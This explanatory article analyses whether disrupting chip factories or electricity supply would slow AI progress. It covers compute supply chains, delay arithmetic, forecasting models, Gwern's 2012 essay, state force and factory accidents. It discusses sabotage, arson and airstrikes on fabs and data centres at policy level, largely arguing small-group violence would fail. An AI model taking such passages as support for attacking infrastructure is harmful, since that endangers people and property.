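# Disrupting chip fabrication or power supply to slow AI development

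## How AI development depends on chip factories and electricity

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from data by doing an enormous number of simple calculations, and they do more each time someone uses them. Specialised chips do this work in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. A company needs more chips and power to train a larger model or serve more users, so an interruption to either supply might slow AI development. Since at least 2012, people have asked whether it would. Some hope to gain time to make AI safe, some want to hold back a rival country, and others want to know how exposed the industry is to accidents and wars. Relevant events range from factory fires and arson to export rules and draft treaties, and they differ widely in how much supply they remove and for how long.

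Compute is the amount of calculation available to train and run AI systems. The world's stock of compute consists of all the AI chips already installed and working, and factories add to it with a flow of new chips. A stoppage at a chip factory reduces this flow, but the installed chips keep running. A power cut at a data centre (a building full of networked computers, with its own power and cooling equipment) idles some of the installed chips without stopping the production of new ones.

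### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that AI training and use require. Nvidia, whose products account for about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, designs its own chips, as do Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Most of these firms send their designs to a fab, a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, instead of making the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

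Most AI chips are leading-edge, meaning they need the newest manufacturing processes. Those processes rely on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which pattern silicon with features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC joins memory and processor in a single package. The finished packages go into servers, which a data-centre operator installs and connects to power and cooling.

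Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, so the firms have to expand together. They also serve customers outside AI. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips in 2025 drove up prices for smartphones, cars and games consoles, which use memory from the same suppliers. A loss of production would affect those buyers too. Huawei is partly independent of these firms. American export controls (rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad without a licence) restricted its access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain, which supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

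AI chips are mostly made and used in different places. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, drawing on customs records, puts the United States' share of all AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia model that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak number of operations per second by that of the H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter of a year, and about 12 million if it takes two. The other four to eight million had been sold but were not yet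 running. A backlog of this size would delay the effect of a sudden halt in production, because operators would keep installing chips made earlier for weeks or months.

The stock of computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year on average from 2022, according to Epoch AI, and roughly tripled in 2025. The most recent figure, from a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is a 2.6-fold increase in one year. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown at a similar pace, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since then but does not find them statistically significant.

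### How much electricity the chips need

An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Data centres also use power for networking and cooling, and lose some in distribution, so Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of all the chips by 2.5 when it estimates how much power AI uses worldwide. Ostrovsky (2026) likewise notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the electricity entering an AI data centre reaches the chips.

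The largest AI data centre operating in November 2026, which serves Anthropic and Amazon, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A site of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) uses as much electricity as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By mid-2026, all AI computing together used tens of gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. AI still accounts for only a few per cent of annual US electricity consumption.

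Many data centre operators no longer depend wholly on the public grid. Because grid connections have been slow to obtain, companies have installed gas turbines on their own land. Ostrovsky cites a 140-megawatt data centre that the AI company xAI brought into operation in 122 days this way. A training run, the weeks or months of calculation that produce a model, needs steady power throughout. Ostrovsky expects developers to link several sites by optical fibre and train one model across them, because the largest runs may soon need more power than any single plant can generate.

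Fabs also need electricity day and night to run their machines, pumps and clean-room air filters. Fabs and data centres mostly draw on different grids, because the fabs are mainly in Taiwan and the largest share of data centres is in the United States. A blackout in Taiwan would halt chip production there but would not cut power to American data centres. Chip production would likewise continue if a blackout in an American city idled a data centre.

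### What a disruption removes, and who causes it

The table sorts disruptions by the thing that goes missing.

| What is lost | Effect on AI compute | When the loss ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fab output | The flow shrinks; the installed stock keeps working | When the fab, or another in its place, reaches full production |
| Materials for chipmaking | Little at first, while reserves last; then the same as lost fab output | When the supplier recovers or fabs find a new one |
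| Finished chips | Destruction shrinks the stock or the flow; a sales ban shifts chips to other buyers | When new chips replace the old, or the ban lapses |
| Power to fabs | The flow shrinks | When power returns and the fab has restarted |
| Power to data centres | Part of the stock stands idle, undamaged | When power returns |

The row for finished chips covers two very different events: the destruction of chips and a government ban on selling them to one country. If a fire or a missile destroys a data centre, its owner has to buy replacement chips from new production and construct another building. The largest sites have gone from bare land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. A sales ban destroys no chips. The world's total stock may grow as it would have anyway while its distribution changes, so a ban can slow AI in one place and speed it up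 slightly in another.

Who or what causes a loss of production matters mainly because it affects how long the loss lasts. After an accident, nobody is trying to prolong the loss, and the plant's owners, customers and government all want production restored. A small group, meaning a few to a few dozen people acting together outside any state, faces the same repair effort and also the police. A state at war can strike again after each repair. As long as governments enforce them, laws and treaties can restrict production without damaging anything, and they can also forbid the new construction that would otherwise make up the loss. A disruption counts as sustained if someone keeps causing it or if the lost capacity takes years to replace.

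*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a qualitative model in which two countries each build up their own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, and may try to degrade the other's. Each input has its own delay between a shortage and the arrival of new capacity, so a country with plenty of chips may still stall for lack of power or water. The model contains no numbers, so it cannot be used to rank these delays. But it suggests that the number of chips lost is not enough to judge the effect of a disruption, because a gap in chip deliveries does little to slow a country where earlier deliveries are still waiting for a power connection.

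### How lost supply becomes lost time

One convenient measure of a disruption is how many months it sets back the world's stock of chips. If the world has as many chips in December as it would otherwise have had in August, the stock is four months behind.

Suppose that the stock of chips doubles every year and that chips never retire. Ignoring retirements introduces little error at present growth rates. Epoch AI ignores them in its own totals because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if every chip lasted forever. Let the stock be 1 on the day that all output stops. Without the stoppage, it would have reached 1.41 after six months, 2 after a year and 4 after two years. If the stoppage lasts six months, the fabs fail to make the 0.41 they would have added in that time, so the stock is still 1 at the restart and is six months behind.

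If output then returns at once to the level it would have had without the stoppage, the missing 0.41 is never made up, but it becomes small relative to what the fabs add afterwards. One year after the stoppage began, the stock is 1.59 instead of 2, a level that undisturbed growth would have reached four months earlier. After two years it is 3.59 instead of 4, and the setback has fallen to slightly less than two months. Such growth above trend after a disruption is called catch-up, and it recovers some of the lost time. It does not require the fabs to make more than they would have made anyway, because normal deliveries are large relative to the reduced stock.

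In general, if the stock grows by a factor g each year and output stops for D years, then t years after the start of the stoppage (once output has resumed) the delay in years is

−ln(1 − (g^D − 1) / g^t) / ln g.

After a six-month halt in production, chip output can jump back to where it would have been only if firms kept building fabs and ordering machines during the halt. That is plausible after an accident at one plant, which does not stop construction elsewhere. It is much less plausible after a war, or after a loss that also hits the makers of chipmaking tools. If capacity also stops growing during the halt, the fabs restart at the level where they stopped, and output stays permanently six months behind its earlier path.

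A partial loss of chip output can cause a longer delay than a total loss if it lasts long enough. Suppose the stock of chips would normally double every year, growing from 1 to 8 over three years. If fabs lost half their output for those three years, they would add 3.5 to the stock instead of 7, leaving it at 4.5, about ten months behind. If the loss were permanent but the remaining output kept doubling every year, the delay would approach twelve months but never exceed it, because a stock half the size is one doubling behind. The delay increases without limit only if the rate of growth falls.

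If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the effect of the six-month stoppage shrinks faster. The stock is about 3.4 months behind one year after the stoppage began and 1.2 months behind after two years. At 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022, it would be about 2.9 months behind after one year and 0.8 months after two.

| Months by which the stock is behind | 6 months after the start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
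|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles yearly; output stops for 6 months, then returns to its old path | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the growth of capacity frozen too | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Stock doubles yearly; half of output lost for 3 years | 2.7 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Stock grows 2.6-fold yearly; output stops for 6 months, then returns to its old path | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

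A power cut at a data centre idles its chips only until the power returns. If a tenth of the world's AI chips lose power for a month, the world loses a tenth of that month's AI computing. Training runs at the affected sites finish about a month late unless the developer moves them elsewhere. An electricity shortage that lasts for years is more serious because there is no power to run newly delivered chips, which affects AI developers much like a loss of fab output.

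### Why AI does not slow down by the same amount

These figures measure the delay in chip supply, but the companies that build the most capable models could avoid part of it by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. If all deliveries stopped for half a year, OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle keep to that pace by raising their joint share to between 30% and 40%, though they would have to outbid other users. Something similar happened in 2026 without any disruption. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the hourly price of AI chips rose by roughly 30% in the first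 months of the year.

This reserve is shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a fifth of world compute and their share grows by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A halt in chip production would then affect the leading developers almost immediately.

Developers can also run their existing chips for longer. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. A company that cannot get new hardware can use only longer runs, and these have limits. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* observed around 2023 that the largest models took months to train and that firms might not find it profitable to stretch a run over years.

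Users would also adapt to a shortage of computing power. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of the best models, push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones, and lead companies to focus on efficiency. It also says efficiency is already improving fast enough for small models to match today's best ones before long.

Algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that get the same result from less compute, would partly offset a halt in chip deliveries. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that it reduces the compute needed for a given result roughly 3.5-fold a year. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to about 37-fold. If the stock of chips normally grows 2.6-fold a year, the central estimate implies that hardware and methods together improve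 about ninefold a year. If deliveries stopped for six months while research continued at full speed, the combined figure would grow by a factor of 1.9 over that period instead of 3.0. Developers would be about two and a half months behind when deliveries resumed, while their chip stock would be six months behind.

Disrupting the supply of chips or power would probably slow research, because new methods come out of experiments, and experiments use compute. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training of released models made up less than a quarter of research and development compute, according to figures Ostrovsky presents. Much of the rest went on trials and on models that the companies never released. With a fixed number of chips, a developer has to choose between larger models and more experiments.

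### A model of AI progress under slower compute growth

Whitfill and his co-authors built this dependence into a forecast. They measure AI progress by the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute grew at a steady exponential rate over much the same period, and the forecast examines what would happen to the time horizon trend if compute growth slowed.

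The model has two equations. In the first, Y = F(A × C), the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithm quality A. In the second, A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, so algorithms improve steadily only if the compute used for experiments keeps growing.

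If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving compute's growth rate would therefore also halve the time horizon's.

For this to hold, each doubling of compute must lengthen the time horizon by the same proportion. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They acknowledge that two families are a narrow base, and the largest models fell a little below the line.

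The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, rather than by 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years late. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period. If the slight weakness of the largest models reflects a real decline in returns, the delays are longer still, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability come seven years late instead of two. The gap between the two paths is more useful than the calendar years, which rest on a trend that ends in 2025.

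The weakest assumption is that compute alone limits research. An appendix to the paper adds human researchers as a second input, with their number still growing as compute slows. Halving the growth of compute then still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, so the additional researchers offset little of the slowdown. AI systems that could do the work of researchers would weaken the result more. If they could improve algorithms rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, progress might continue or even accelerate without new hardware, a possibility the model excludes by construction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly compensating. It also described substantial automation of AI research as likely once time horizons reached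 tens of hours.

In the model, when compute stops growing, algorithmic progress slows gradually over months. A stoppage of a few weeks would therefore delay AI less than it delayed growth in the stock of chips. If a disruption lasted for years, the rate of algorithmic progress would fall to match the slower growth of compute, and the delay in AI would approach the delay in chips.

### Could a delay store up a later jump?

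Opponents of slowing AI often make the overhang argument, which holds that a delay only postpones progress and then releases it all at once. While a limit on compute is in force, investors keep their money, researchers go on having ideas, and engineers design better chips. When the limit ends, developers use all three for a much larger training run than they could have attempted before. Capabilities that would have arrived over several years arrive within months, and governments and safety researchers have less time to react than under steady growth. On this view, a temporary disruption could be worse than no disruption.

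Whether that follows depends on what accumulates during the disruption. Under a ban on large training runs, fabs keep producing chips and operators keep installing them, so a reserve of hardware is ready when the ban ends. A power shortage at data centres has a similar effect to a lesser degree, since chips may be stored in warehouses until there is power to run them. A halt in fab output builds no such reserve. Money can accumulate, but it cannot buy chips that haven't been made, and new fabs take years to build. In the worked example, the stock of chips climbs back towards its old path but never rises above it. It could do so only if the fabs produced more than they would have without the disruption.

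Ideas can accumulate more easily than chips, but this is limited too, because research depends on experiments. A method that works in a small trial may fail in a large model, and developers short of compute cannot run the large trial. It is also uncertain whether money would accumulate. Investors have financed data centres because revenue from better models has grown fast, and a long stall might drive them away rather than leave them with more to spend.

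Critics of the overhang argument add that if a disruption makes AI reach a dangerous level two years later, people have two more years to prepare, even if progress jumps at the end. Defenders answer that preparation depends on having advanced systems to study, so years without them are less useful. The disagreement is partly about safety research and partly about how sharp the final jump would be. It would be sharpest after the kind of disruption that let unused chips keep accumulating.

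## Gwern's 2012 argument that states could slow chip progress and small groups could not

In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the independent writer Gwern Branwen concluded that a government or an alliance of governments could deliberately slow the improvement of chips by controlling the factories that make them, but that a terrorist group could not. He published the essay ten years before the release of ChatGPT and has added to it since, and some of its premises have held up better than others.

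Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip grows exponentially. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that the original version predicted the number would double every year from 1965 to 1975, and it did. Later versions allowed slightly longer for each doubling and covered other quantities, such as the speed of the transistors or the amount of memory on a chip. In the most common version today, the number of transistors doubles every two years. For decades this meant the same money bought more calculation each year.

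Gwern wanted to know whether slower chip progress could change which of two kinds of advanced AI came first. Whole brain emulation would simulate a particular human brain in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. A designed AI would be a program with general, human-level abilities that engineers had built from scratch. Estimates of the computing power needed for an emulation ran from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, so the estimated dates for a powerful enough supercomputer ran from 2019 to 2111. A designed AI might need as much, or far less if programmers found efficient methods. Slower hardware would therefore delay emulation more than designed AI, and people who thought emulations especially dangerous might welcome that. Gwern asked only whether the policy was feasible and did not recommend it. He wrote that delaying economic growth leads to deaths, that only a very solid case could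 justify it, and that he could not supply one.

The choice between brain emulation and designed AI has not arisen. When Gwern posted the essay online, one reader objected that emulation would come too late to matter, because designed AI was already useful in industry while nobody could emulate even a flatworm. The objection has held up so far. Today's leading systems are not brain emulations, and they need enormous amounts of compute, so a limit on chips would slow the kind of AI that Gwern expected it to favour.

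Moore's law also matters less to AI than Gwern assumed, because a developer can buy more chips as well as better ones. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. If chips had stopped improving while fabs kept making more of them, most of that growth could have continued, though it would have required more money and electricity. A government that wanted to slow AI through hardware would have to limit how many chips the fabs make as well as how good they are.

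### Rising costs and few factories

Each generation of chips needs a more expensive fab, a tendency called Moore's second law or Rock's law. In 2004 one investor put the doubling time for the cost of a fab at three years, and an older version of the law had the cost of chipmaking tools doubling every four. The prices that Gwern collected rose more slowly. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004 and $5 billion in 2010, and a fab that TSMC plans for 2028 will cost more than $32 billion. Before adjusting for inflation, those figures imply a doubling roughly every seven years. The rise was also uneven. One research firm estimated in 2003 that a fab cost no more than in the late 1990s, although it produced more.

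Even at the slower rate, fabs become extremely expensive. Gwern compared a $26 billion projection for a fab that TSMC expected to start in 2015 with the Manhattan Project, which cost $25 to $30 billion in 2012 money. Fewer companies can afford each new generation. Twenty manufacturers made chips at the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, but only five did at the 22- and 20-nanometre generation of about 2012. His case on this point is now stronger, because TSMC alone makes nearly all AI chips.

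Gwern argued that progress would slow even if pressure on large fabs, such as a ban or a tax, pushed chip production into many small ones, because the small fabs would make worse and more expensive chips. He said the industry is centralised because small fabs cannot compete. Manufacturers get cheaper and better at making a product the more of it they have made, a pattern called the experience curve, which researchers have found in some sixty industries. His historical example is an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose builders used 1,979 vacuum tubes of a cheap, mass-produced type. IBM was setting up a plant to make special computer-quality tubes at much higher cost, but the Princeton engineers found that tubes made in large batches often failed less than premium ones.

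Gwern also did not expect secret fabs. A fab draws tens of megawatts, needs miles of pipe for purified water and takes millions of hours of labour to build, so a government could hardly overlook one. Illegal drug laboratories, by contrast, are numerous because they are small and use old, simple chemistry.

If AI progress depends on chips, and a few very large plants make them, then whoever controls those plants can influence the pace. Gwern listed ways to slow it, from withdrawing research subsidies, through regulation and fines, to military force. He acknowledged that Moore's law had held for about sixty years, but thought this was weak evidence of what it could withstand, because conditions had been unusually favorable. No major war had reached the countries that made chips, governments had paid for much of the research, and nobody had tried to slow chip progress.

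### Why a small group would fail

Several early readers read the essay as a call to bomb factories. Gwern had meant the opposite, and he rewrote the opening to make clear that terrorism would not work. He gave four reasons.

Gwern's first reason is that an owner can protect a fab against armed intruders for a trivial fraction of its construction budget, because fabs are large, expensive buildings that stand apart from their neighbours. Protecting one against a national army would be far more difficult, but no terrorist group in the countries with fabs has an army's weapons. The military writer John Robb had predicted that drones would put small groups on a level with states. Gwern suspected that drones would make no net difference or would favour the defenders, because governments and companies can afford far more of them, with better sensors, than any intruder. Attackers and defenders have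 both since gained cheaper and more capable drones, so Gwern's view of which side gains more remains a guess.

Gwern's second reason is that terrorist groups rarely achieve their goals. In his summary of the research, only a few per cent succeed, and such groups change their aims, refuse compromises and provoke reactions that damage their own cause. He argued that members often join for companionship rather than because they have weighed the likely results. Environmental extremists could point to well-documented harm and had widespread public sympathy, yet they had managed little beyond minor arson and vandalism. A group with a more obscure grievance would probably do worse.

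That evidence is open to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has similarly claimed that terrorism achieves less than nonviolence. In the discussion of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a critic replied that the academic literature is biased, because few researchers want to publish a paper that finds violence effective and few reviewers want to approve one. Another participant pointed to Hamas's failure to bring Palestinian independence closer. Neither point settles the matter. Publication bias could make violence look less effective than it is, but only a very large bias could make a good success rate look like a few per cent.

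Gwern also argued that because most people regard violence as a last resort, those who choose it tend to be the people who think the danger is most urgent, and they are often the ones who have overestimated it most. Philosophers have formalised this as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that twenty people consider the same drastic act, which would in fact do harm, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With a hundred people it exceeds 99%. Nearly everyone judges correctly, but whoever acts is one of the few who were mistaken. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the highest bid usually comes from the person who most overrated the prize. The usual remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for each person to give weight to the fact that others with the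 same information have held back.

The curse is a good reason to distrust one's own case for drastic action, but someone may still act. As more people come to believe that AI is dangerous, the chance rises that one of them will wrongly decide such action is justified. In 2012 Gwern could assume that hardly anyone cared about the subject. By 2023 prominent researchers and company heads had signed a public letter calling for a six-month halt to the largest AI experiments. Attempts at violence are therefore more likely than he supposed, although the argument gives no reason to expect them to succeed more often.

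His third reason is that states suppress such groups and the industry recovers. He cited al-Qaeda, whose leader ended up hiding in a house in Pakistan and emailing his remaining followers. Groups of this kind that last do so as local branches with local grievances. Gwern thought such a group might, at worst, damage facilities in a single country and its neighbours. Manufacturers would then rebuild elsewhere and expand their other fabs, and the delay would last years rather than decades.

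A delay of a few years looked small when forecasters expected brain emulations in the 2040s. It looks larger now that the signatories of the 2023 letter have asked for a pause of six months. The recovery that Gwern described also depends on having fabs elsewhere to expand, and few fabs outside Taiwan now make AI chips. But his estimate of years assumes that a group has disabled whole factories, which his first two reasons make very unlikely. A war could more plausibly cause losses on that scale.

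The last reason is that success would offer a group's followers nothing. If the plan worked, the world would look the same, only without faster chips. Nobody could tell whether a catastrophe had been averted, and nobody would receive land, office or glory. Gwern remarked that no soldier throws himself on a grenade for the sake of a cost-benefit equation. This reason is the least convincing of the four, because people do sometimes turn to violence to prevent something they consider monstrous, and they may value the act itself or the attention it brings. The record of actual groups, such as the arsonists who cut power lines in Berlin, is better evidence than reasoning about motives.

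### The cost of independent power

A group unable to reach a fab might try to interrupt its electricity instead. Gwern thought this would also take more skill than almost any terrorist attack had shown, and that fabs could easily defend against it by generating their own power. The Berlin arsons have cast doubt on his claim about skill, so his argument now depends more on fabs being able to generate their own power.

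Gwern estimated that a fab used up to 60 megawatts and that a power plant cost between $1 million and $7 million per megawatt, with natural gas at the bottom of that range and solar near the top. At the highest price, a fab could supply its own power for $420 million, about 2% of the cost of a $20 billion fab. The company would recover part of that by buying less power from the grid. Gwern thought chipmakers would need a reason to spend the money, and he expected the first successful attack to persuade all the others at once, much as airline passengers have resisted hijackers since the attacks of September 2001.

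The same calculation for an AI data centre gives a less reassuring result. The table assumes a one-gigawatt site that costs $50 billion, including its chips. Many sites cost more, which would lower the percentages.

| | Fab | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 60 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Cost of the site | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Own power at $7 million per MW | $420 million (2%) | $7 billion (14%) |
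| Own power at $1 million per MW | $60 million (0.3%) | $1 billion (2%) |

For every dollar invested, the data centre uses almost seven times as much electricity as the fab. An owner might readily accept 2% as insurance but would hesitate at 14%. The data centre's owner also has less to insure against, because a power cut leaves its chips idle but intact, whereas it can ruin the wafers a fab is processing.

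The conclusion for fabs does not depend much on the figures. If a newer fab drew 300 megawatts instead of 60 and still cost $20 billion, its own power plant would add about 10% to that cost at the highest unit price and 1.5% at the lowest. The unit prices are a bigger problem because they date from around 2008 and equipment costs have changed.

Gwern did not foresee that data centre operators would generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection, as xAI did with its gas turbines. This changes the meaning of the 14%, because a company that has to build a power plant to open at all does not count the plant as a cost of security. The xAI case also suggests that an operator who lost grid power for a long time could replace a good part of it within months, if turbines were available. Gwern's reply is more accurate about what an owner could do than about what every owner has done,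 since operators that still rely on the grid have made no such investment.

### Whether governments would agree, or use force

Berglas (2008) suggested controlling chips in order to control AI before Gwern did. *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* proposed a moratorium on the production of faster computers. Berglas feared that a program about as good at programming as people are would improve itself repeatedly until no one could control it. He reasoned that a small team anywhere might write such a program, but nobody can make advanced chips in a garage. Governments already restricted nuclear weapons fuel on the same principle, because making the fuel is much harder than making a bomb from it. Berglas hoped to gain a few decades or perhaps centuries.

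Berglas's own estimates count against his plan. He calculated that a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop computer would match the human brain, and he thought that engineers could soon build one. He also wrote that ignorance of how to write the software, rather than a shortage of computing power, usually held AI back. If so, a moratorium would begin when the hardware was almost good enough, and it would not restrict the software research that was still needed. He later gave up the idea. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that he no longer thought anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

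Gwern was more hopeful about feasibility, and he also used nuclear weapons as a comparison. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as twenty countries might have them by 1964. Only five did, and Gwern counted eight by 2012, while several others had abandoned their weapons or programmes. He argued that chips should be easier to hold back, because stopping Moore's law requires only that nobody improves on the best existing product. To match Moore's law, North Korea would have to double the power of its weapons every eighteen months. Starting at 50 kilotons, it would need ten doublings, or fifteen years, to match the largest bomb ever tested, and would then have to keep doubling. No new nuclear state has come close to matching the leading states' designs. Much of the necessary skill is unwritten and held only by experienced staff, and Gwern thought the same was true of leading-edge chips.

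A reader objected that the comparison ignores who gained from the nuclear treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so the strongest states had good reason to enforce it. An agreement to end progress in chips would require the leading producers to give up their advantage, and each would be tempted to continue while the others stopped. Gwern answered that a country that defied the agreement would need decades to catch up without foreign suppliers. That may be true, but it applies only to countries that are behind, and the objection was mainly about those ahead. The United States has since used the concentration of chipmaking in a way that largely fits the objection, imposing export controls that hold back China while its own companies continue.

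Gwern doubted that China would join an effort to slow chip progress, because its government depended on economic growth, its largest companies would resist, and its officials saw international agreements as tools of a system stacked against them. They also believed that China was entitled to develop as the West had. In 2012 every leading fab was in the United States or an allied country, but the architect of a Chinese processor expected to match Intel by about 2031. If that happened, China would be one of the governments able to control chipmaking, but it would have little wish to do so.

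Gwern thought states had the power to slow chip progress by force, but he put his confidence that no state would ever attack fabs to delay AI at "~100%". When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own. The government did not attack, even though the danger was obvious and the rival was known, and Gwern thought the case for attacking fabs was much weaker.

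A single act of restraint cannot support that much certainty. Gwern's essay contains a counterexample, in a passage from the psychologist Steven Pinker about countries that gave up their nuclear programmes, some after an Israeli air strike. States do sometimes bomb a rival's technology to delay it, at least when the rival is weaker. The prediction is also narrow. It covers only conventional attacks on fabs meant to delay advanced AI, so neither a missile hitting a fab in an ordinary war nor sabotage of a data centre would refute it. Unlike in 2012, people now propose such force openly. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, Yudkowsky argued for it in *Time* magazine in the same week as the 2023 letter. Later writers have worked out how states might threaten each other's AI projects.

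### Whether investors would rebuild

Other readers questioned whether the loss of fabs would slow the industry for long, whoever caused it. One thought that fabs were cheap, that customers in rich countries would reluctantly pay ten times as much for processors, and that the luxury end of the market alone could finance further progress. Gwern disagreed, because the most expensive Intel processor he could find in an online shop cost about $1,050, which suggested that few buyers would pay more. He expected a tenfold price rise to be catastrophic for companies with large data centres.

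The reader has turned out to be closer to the truth about AI. A gigawatt site can power about 400,000 chips if each needs 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. If the site costs $50 billion, that is $125,000 per chip. This figure covers the building, network and power supply as well as the processor, but it shows that AI companies will spend far more on computing than the buyers Gwern had in mind. If supply were lost, they would bid high for the remaining chips, and anyone who built a new fab would profit from those prices.

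Gwern had wondered whether a chipmaker could survive the destruction of one or two fabs, given that TSMC's revenue in 2010 was about $14 billion. Another reader replied that the firm's size did not matter, because investors decide whether to fund a new fab based on the profit they expect from it, not the money already lost in an old one. A disaster might bankrupt the fab's owner, but another company would buy the site or build its own fab. Investors would stay out of the industry only if losses were frequent enough that they expected to lose the next fab too.

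A state could keep up such a series far more easily than a small group could. But the reader's argument is about whether anyone would rebuild, not how long customers would wait in the meantime. Gwern believed, based on accidents at memory-chip and disk-drive factories, that even one brief interruption could keep prices high for years.

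## Accidents that stopped chip and disk-drive factories

Fires, power cuts, earthquakes and floods have all stopped factories that make chips or disk drives. Most fabs returned to full operation within days or weeks, according to their owners. The 2011 floods in Thailand had a longer effect. They halted a large part of the world's hard-disk production, and prices took about two years to return to their earlier low, then fell more slowly than before the floods. Gwern concluded that a temporary loss of production can set a technology back permanently. However, his conclusion depends on how much of the damage the floods caused, since disk drives had other troubles at the time.

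### Short stoppages at fabs

A fab usually loses more production than it would have made during the stoppage itself. An interruption often ruins the wafers that are inside machines at the time, and technicians then have to check and restart the equipment. A wafer takes eight to twelve weeks to pass through a memory fab, according to an analyst quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, so customers may not notice the loss until weeks later, when the ruined wafers would have become finished chips.

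On 8 December 2010, a voltage drop interrupted power for 0.07 seconds at Toshiba's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which made flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and solid-state drives. In a statement reproduced by Charette, a risk specialist who writes for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Toshiba said the plant was close to full operation again about two and a half days later. It also warned its shipments could be 20% lower for two months, which would have cut the world's supply by 7.5%.

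The 20% was an early forecast and probably much too high, though Gwern treats it as the actual loss. In StorageNewsletter's *Toshiba NAND Fab Suffers Power Outage Last Week*, the consultancy Objective Analysis pointed out that only a very small percentage of a fab's wafers are inside machines at any moment. It expected Toshiba's loss to be 5% or less, and world supply to fall by 2% or 3% for two months.

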